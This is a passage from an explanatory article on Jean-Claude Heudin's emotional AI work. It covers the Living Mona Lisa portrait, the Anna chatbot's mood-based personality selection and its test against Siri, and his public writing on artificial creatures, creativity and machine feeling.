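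The engine sent the display an emotion, its intensity and instructions for the eyes, which could follow the main spectator, avoid them or stay fixed. A 55-inch screen showed a 3D model of more than 500,000 polygons at the painting's original size. Mona Lisa could smile, frown, blink and turn her head by up to 50 degrees. In this first version, only her face could express emotion, and only one at a time. Heudin wanted a later version to move her hands and look sad and surprised at once.

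The portrait debuted at the Futur en Seine festival in Paris in June 2015. Heudin wrote that everyone who interacted with it was impressed by Mona Lisa's "presence", but he reported no measurements or number of participants. Pierre Berger, who reviewed the show in Diccan's *Aziosmanoff* (2015), was disappointed. He saw visitors struggle to widen the smile or make the head turn, though some experienced visitors got more out of it with help from the team. Berger thought such a reserved character would do better in a private room than in a noisy public hall. He also noted that such interactions usually disappoint and that the portrait was only a prototype.

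The press was more enthusiastic. Gulf News, in *Artinabox brings the digital ‘Living Mona Lisa’ from Paris to Abu Dhabi*, cited more than 300 articles and instant critical acclaim, though its own piece reads like publicity for the exhibitor. Khaleej Times reported in *How about a digital Mona Lisa?* (2015) that the portrait was on show at the Abu Dhabi Art fair that November. Both papers named Aziosmanoff as the creator, but a 2021 event notice from the gallery L'Expo Montmartre described him as co-creator with Heudin.

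There were also plans to sell digital versions for "a few hundred euros" and miniatures to wear as pendants, according to *A “living” Mona Lisa*, a note on MIRL, an art history site at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

### Using mood to choose a reply

Heudin next put the engine into a conversational agent, Anna, to solve the problem he had found with Ms House. In *Emotion Selection in a Multi-Personality Conversational Agent* (2017), he went back to twelve personalities and gave each a fixed point in Lövheim's cube. A personality's weight now depends on how close its point is to Anna's current state:

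wᵢ = 1 − d(Pᵢ, Pₘ)/√3.

Here *Pᵢ* is the personality's point, *Pₘ* is Anna's state, and √3 is the longest distance in the cube. A personality at exactly Anna's state has a weight of 1, and one at the opposite corner has a weight of 0. The selector ignores personalities that produce no response and draws at random from the rest, as before. The last column below shows the formula's result when Anna's state is neutral, with all three chemicals at 0.5.

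| Personality | Manner | Serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | Teases and insults | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Alone | Reacts when the user is silent | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Machina | Knows that it is artificial | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83 |
| House | Sarcastic | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Hal | Like the computer in *2001* | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Silent | Says little | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.77 |
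| Eliza | Turns statements into questions | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Calm | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | Gives vague advice | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Funny | Tells jokes | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Samantha | Warm and talkative | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Sexy | Talks about pleasure and sex | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |

The weights are similar. If every personality except Alone has a reply, Neutral has an 11.5% chance of selection and Insulting has 6.9%. Each would have a 9.1% chance if the draw ignored emotion, so Anna's emotional state has only a small effect. Heudin wrote that the draw would rarely pick an unsuitable personality, but his formula does so fairly often unless few personalities have a reply. A steeper formula would do so less often. For instance, raising every weight to the tenth power would give Neutral a 45% chance and Insulting 0.3%.

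The positions, which Heudin called arbitrary, also cause a problem. If Anna were at the anger corner, Sexy would have a weight of 0.47 and Insulting only 0.26, so she would be more likely to flirt with the user than to insult them.

Heudin saw some replies that missed the point. When a user asked what artificial intelligence is, Anna once answered, "Have you lost faith in yourself?" He suggested that either the chosen personality had produced a bad answer or the selector had picked the wrong personality. He also noted that the twelve points left parts of the cube empty.

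### Testing Anna against Siri

Heudin asked 30 university students, aged 18 to 25, to have a short conversation in English with Anna and another with Apple's Siri, which served as the emotionally neutral agent. The order was random, and he asked the students to type the same things to both. They filled in a questionnaire after each conversation.

| Question | Siri | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed human-like | 21 | 28 |
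| Tried to make the conversation more interesting | 13 | 25 |
| Was enjoyable to talk to | 18 | 24 |
| Used emotions at appropriate moments | 12 | 23 |
| Would be the student's choice as a friend | 11 | 19 |
| Was the better agent | 9 | 21 |

Anna came out ahead on every question. Students called it "interesting" and funny, though sometimes "rude". If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as the 21 to 9 on which agent was better would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 19 to 11 on friendship about 20% of the time. The first result is therefore fairly strong for such a small group, while the second is weak.

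The comparison can't show that emotion caused the difference. Siri was designed to carry out tasks, and it answered the question about artificial intelligence with links to Wikipedia. The students could also tell which system was which, because Siri ran on an iPad and Anna in a browser on a PC.

In a 2018 journal version of the paper, Heudin added a third system to the comparison, a chatbot that used only the Neutral personality and had the same web interface as Anna. Anna generally scored better than both this chatbot and Siri. The added comparison controlled for some of the differences between Anna and Siri, but Anna still had eleven more personalities and many more jokes than the Neutral chatbot. To test the emotion engine itself, Heudin would have needed to compare Anna with a version that had all twelve personalities but chose among them without regard to emotion. He acknowledged that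 a test with 30 people could give only an indication, and he planned larger tests and a comparison of selection methods.

Anna also still relied on prepared lines. Its remarks about "unexpected runtime errors" and getting the last word had appeared in Ms House's sample conversation six years earlier. Large language models have since replaced hand-built dialogue systems of this kind. They generate new replies after learning from huge amounts of text, and a designer can describe a personality in a paragraph instead of writing hundreds of rules. Researchers now use them for an agent's behaviour as well as its words, as in a 2026 paper by Lucie Galland, Chloé Clavel and Magalie Ochs listed by the French laboratory LIS.

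## What has he told the public about robots, creativity and the dangers of AI?

Heudin's best-documented books for the public are histories of attempts to build artificial beings. He has also spoken about whether machines can create and feel, but he has said very little about whether AI is dangerous.

### Two histories of artificial creatures

*Les créatures artificielles*, subtitled *des automates aux mondes virtuels* ("from automata to virtual worlds"), came out in January 2008. In January 2006, Heudin (2006) had told readers of his blog that he was finishing a reference book of nearly 800 pages with more than 200 illustrations. The library record for the published book gives 494 pages, so either he had been counting manuscript pages or he shortened the book considerably.

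The book covers more than two thousand years and mixes real machines with imaginary ones. The real ones include the animated statues of antiquity, the figures that strike the hours on old clocks, robot dogs and computer viruses. The imaginary ones include the clay Golem of Jewish legend, Frankenstein's monster and the paranoid computer of Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, which later inspired one of Anna's twelve personalities.

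Heudin connected myth and engineering in his blog posts from that time. In *Daedalus and Artifical Creatures*, written after a holiday in Crete, Heudin (2006) presented Daedalus, the mythical architect of the Labyrinth, as an important figure in the history of artificial creatures because legend credits him with wooden "moving statues". In another post he described the clock at Strasbourg, where one cherub turns an hourglass and another hits a gong. He saw it as a step towards the automata that Jacques de Vaucanson and the Jaquet-Droz family built in the eighteenth century.

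This long view shows a wish that people have had for centuries, but it can also hide how much the machines differ. A cherub on a clock repeats one fixed movement, whereas a digital organism copies itself with errors, and after many generations its descendants may do things the programmer never planned.

Heudin's publisher, Odile Jacob, presented the book by asking whether warnings against playing God were out of date and whether people should stop fearing artificial life. Odile Jacob's summary doesn't include Heudin's answers, so the suggestion that the fear is old-fashioned may be the publisher's own. The third part of the book covers the long-term future, including its ethical and cultural problems.

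*Robots et avatars* (November 2009) is a shorter introduction to the same subject, with colour pictures, for readers of all ages. It starts with Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek legend who fell in love with his statue Galatea, and treats robots, cyborgs and avatars as Galatea's descendants. Most of the examples Heudin's publisher lists come from popular culture, including *Metropolis*, *Star Wars*, Lara Croft and *The Sims*.

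In a blog post recommending the book, Heudin wrote that it shows trends towards a "symbiotic future" in which creator and creation mix. He didn't explain the phrase there. In everyday use, symbiosis suggests that both sides benefit, but biologists also use the word for parasites and their hosts.

### Could an artificial creature be alive?

*Les créatures artificielles* raises the question of whether people are about to create life, and if so, what kind. Heudin gave part of an answer on his blog in March 2006, when he discussed Tierra, Avida and LifeDrop, programs in which digital organisms evolve by mutating and recombining "digital DNA". He thought some of these organisms were getting closer to meeting the biological definition of life, since they had most of the features biologists consider necessary. But he left open whether any of them was really alive, and whether their evolution could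 go on producing new things indefinitely.

The objection that a simulation of a thing isn't the thing works better against some features of life than others. When a digital organism copies itself, the computer's memory really does contain a second copy, and if the copies differ and some spread faster, they really do evolve. But in Tierra, although processor time plays the part of energy, the organism doesn't take in matter or use it to build and repair a body. Whether digital organisms are alive therefore depends a lot on whether the definition of life requires a metabolism.

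In January 2006 Heudin considered the glider in Conway's Game of Life as a model of a minimal living creature. He used the concept of autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to describe systems that continually rebuild themselves. The glider partly fits, because it keeps re-forming as it moves, and Heudin coloured in the dead cells around it as a kind of membrane. But most collisions destroy it, so he concluded that it was too simple to be a convincing model of life.

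People who own artificial creatures often use a much lower standard. That same month, Heudin began a post about Furby, a talking toy, with an imaginary exchange in which somebody calls the toy alive because it moves and speaks. But he complained that it reacted slowly and repeated itself, and he wasn't sure how well it learned. In February he wrote about the Nabaztag, a plain white rabbit with moving ears and a Wi-Fi connection. He thought it was popular partly because its simple design let people see whatever they wanted in it. He reached a similar conclusion about EVA's visitors a year later.

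In *Vallée de l'étrange et barrière de complexité*, Heudin (2012) asked whether anyone could build creatures that people couldn't tell from living beings. The "uncanny valley" of the title is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that people feel uneasy about a robot that looks almost human. Heudin argued that designers who start from the latest technology get interesting and often useful results that are still very far from what nature produces. He thought this was as true of the robots of 2012 as of clockwork automata.

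That judgement is now out of date for conversation by text, since people often can't tell a language model from a person. This progress partly supports starting from nature, as Heudin did in his own research, because neural networks began as an imitation of the brain. But much of the later improvement came from faster chips and more data, which is close to the approach he criticised. His judgement holds up better for bodies, since engineers still assemble nearly all robots from manufactured parts, while an animal grows from a single cell.

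### Deep learning without much mathematics

In *Comprendre le Deep Learning* ("Understanding deep learning"), dated November 2016, Heudin turned from the history of machines to how they work. He explains what neural networks are, when to use them and whether they are hard to build. The 188-page book contains programming examples and reduces the mathematics to simple operations. This follows a principle from his blog, where he wrote in French in April 2006 that supposedly "too complicated" theories can be explained simply, without creating a gap between scientists and educated readers.

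The basic calculation in a neural network is simple. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 1, and the weights are 0.8 and −0.2. The output is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.8. A common learning rule changes each weight by the error times the input times a small constant, here 0.5. The first weight rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second from −0.2 to 0.2, so the next output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, much closer to 1. A deep network has many layers of neurons, and usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's output, because otherwise the layers could be replaced by a single one. It is much harder to explain why a network with millions of weights gives a particular answer.

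Heudin's other books include *La vie artificielle* ("Artificial life") and *L'évolution au bord du chaos* ("Evolution at the edge of chaos"), which are probably among the works on complexity and artificial life that the 2007 library record credits to him. The second title echoes Langton's hypothesis, which Heudin helped to test in 1997. He has also written books on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, digital immortality and living with AI, but their subjects alone don't show what he argues.

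It is also unclear how readers received the books he wrote alone, because reviews are scarce. The bookseller describes *Comprendre le Deep Learning* as a new, updated edition, which suggests that the first edition found some readers.

### Can a machine be creative?

Heudin made his clearest public statements on creativity and emotion in a talk at Societe Generale in April 2019, where he argued that machines could reproduce creative methods. In its article about the talk, the bank introduced the question of machine creativity as "already settled", which was its own wording rather than Heudin's.

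According to Societe Generale, Heudin said that art has always taken inspiration from nature, and that people who work with digital DNA and algorithms do the same, so their work is creative too. He added that creativity is neither magical nor innate. Some methods help people to be more creative, he said, and a computer can carry them out as algorithms.

In a February 2006 post, he described how the architect Antoni Gaudí based a column on the way leaves spiral around an oleander branch. A program could draw such a spiral by placing a leaf, moving up one centimetre, turning 60 degrees and repeating. The seventh leaf would then be directly above the first. But the program wouldn't include Gaudí's best idea, which was to model a column on a branch.

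This points to a gap in the argument, because a method can help people to be creative without being all there is to creativity. The French writers' group Oulipo had a method called S+7, in which a writer replaces every noun in a text with the seventh noun after it in a dictionary. A computer can do this instantly, but most of the results are nonsense, and the writer still has to notice the good ones.

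Heudin could reply that a computer can choose too. A genetic algorithm does so in every round, by score. But somebody has to supply the score, and it's much easier to count the 1s in a string of digits than to measure the quality of a poem. A program can also learn to score from examples of what people like, although it may then favour work similar to those examples.

Go is an easier case because the rules decide who wins. The description of Heudin's deep learning book mentions AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that some commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. Nobody had written down a method for finding it. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it searched ahead during the game. This supports Heudin's conclusion better than his own argument does, because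 it means machines can produce original work even where nobody can describe how people do it.

A different objection is that a machine has no experience to draw on. In *cdscope 421*, published by the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, the mathematician Cédric Villani argued that an intelligent being uses its experience and sensations to work on a problem. In his view, ChatGPT does none of this and is only a sophisticated mathematical formula applied to a body of texts. Villani was writing about intelligence, not responding to Heudin, but the same argument applies to creativity.

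A formula can produce something new and valuable, so calling a program a formula doesn't settle whether it is creative. If "creative" means only new and valuable, AlphaGo's move was creative. Villani's point about experience is stronger for works that people expect to express something, such as a poem about grief. For those works, it is also a problem for Heudin, who doubts that machines feel anything. His doubt is compatible with machine creativity only if a work can be creative without expressing its maker's feelings.

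He may have meant, more modestly, that people are still the creators when they use algorithms. In the bank's translation, he said that "we" are being creative when "we" work with them. His music project, Angelia, fits this reading because he presents it as a way to extend the artist's abilities.

### Does a machine feel anything?

When asked whether a machine feels, Heudin answered, "I don't think so", and added that it was a philosophical question. He said a machine can express emotions, recognise them in others and even embody them, but can't feel pain, which he called fundamental to much of what people do.

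Heudin had spent years building machines that express emotions when the Living Joconde appeared in 2015. TimesLIVE's *Mona's in a mood again* (2015) quoted him as saying that the portrait reacts "according to her mood". In his emotion engine, a mood is only a state of the program, so he could talk about the portrait's mood without believing that it felt anything, though a newspaper reader would have had no way of knowing that.

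A machine's inability to feel pain doesn't show that it has no feelings at all, since a few people are born unable to feel physical pain and still feel joy, fear and sadness. But Heudin offered pain only as an example, and he may have been thinking of bodily feeling in general. His 2016 paper cites A. D. Craig's work on interoception, the sense of the body's own condition, which includes hunger, warmth and a racing heart. People who can't feel pain usually have most of these sensations, but the Living Joconde had no body to sense.

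Functionalists, philosophers who define a mental state by what it does, would question whether a body is necessary. They would say that fear is whatever state responds to danger, takes over attention, prompts escape and leaves a lasting memory. A machine with such a state would be afraid, whatever it was made of. Heudin's emotion engine falls far short even of that standard. It changes a facial expression or the odds of a reply, and the portrait has nothing to lose if it shows anger at the wrong moment. But we can infer little from its limits about more complex machines, so his cautious "I don't think so" is easier to defend than a definite no.

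His own work is a good reason to be cautious about judging machines by their behaviour. If an engineer can make a portrait smile by changing three numbers, its smile is poor evidence of happiness. It is also hard to prove that a machine feels nothing, because outward signs would be unreliable evidence of that too.

Heudin concluded that AI is "a fantastic tool, but the human role remains central". AI's lack of feeling supports this for some kinds of work but not others. A patient who has just had bad news may want comfort from somebody who can care, but nobody thinks arithmetic needs a person at its centre just because a calculator has no feelings. When a bank decides on loans, the better reason to keep people involved is that somebody must answer for the decision. The bank's article doesn't report whether Heudin made that argument.

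### The dangers of AI

Neither the bank's article nor the publisher's summaries of his books give Heudin's views on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task), the singularity (a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow), autonomous weapons, job losses or regulation. No statement of his on these subjects since 2023 has been found either. His most recent known talk, in March 2026, was about music. His books on Asimov's laws and on living with AI are the most likely places to find such views.

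After the 2019 talk, Heudin answered the Proust questionnaire, a traditional list of personal questions, as a machine might. The machine dreams of gaining consciousness, which is also its worst fear. The historical figure it hates most is Alan Turing, and the event it likes least is GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Societe Generale presented the answers as role play, so the GDPR joke isn't evidence that Heudin opposes regulation.

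His blog posts from 2006 touch on smaller risks. In the March post on digital organisms, he noted that they live in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and called this a "sort of protection barrier". The organisms' code consists of instructions for the simulated processor, so it normally couldn't run if some of it ended up elsewhere in the real computer. A flaw in the program that creates the virtual machine could still let code out. Heudin also asked whether digital organisms could live directly in a computer's memory, which would remove the barrier and make them much more like computer viruses.

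In February 2006, Heudin responded to someone who had told him that digital screens would leave people alone and stuck at home. He thought people would keep moving and take their screens everywhere. Smartphones soon proved him right about that, but he didn't address the worry about loneliness, which people can feel even when they're out among others.

He was more worried that companies would keep robot technology to themselves. When Sony announced the end of its robot dog AIBO in early 2006, after selling more than 150,000, he suggested releasing the technology as open source so that it wouldn't be lost. He also wanted the makers of the Nabaztag, an Internet-connected rabbit, to open it up to owners so that they could invent uses the company hadn't thought of. He didn't discuss the risk that this could also help attackers.
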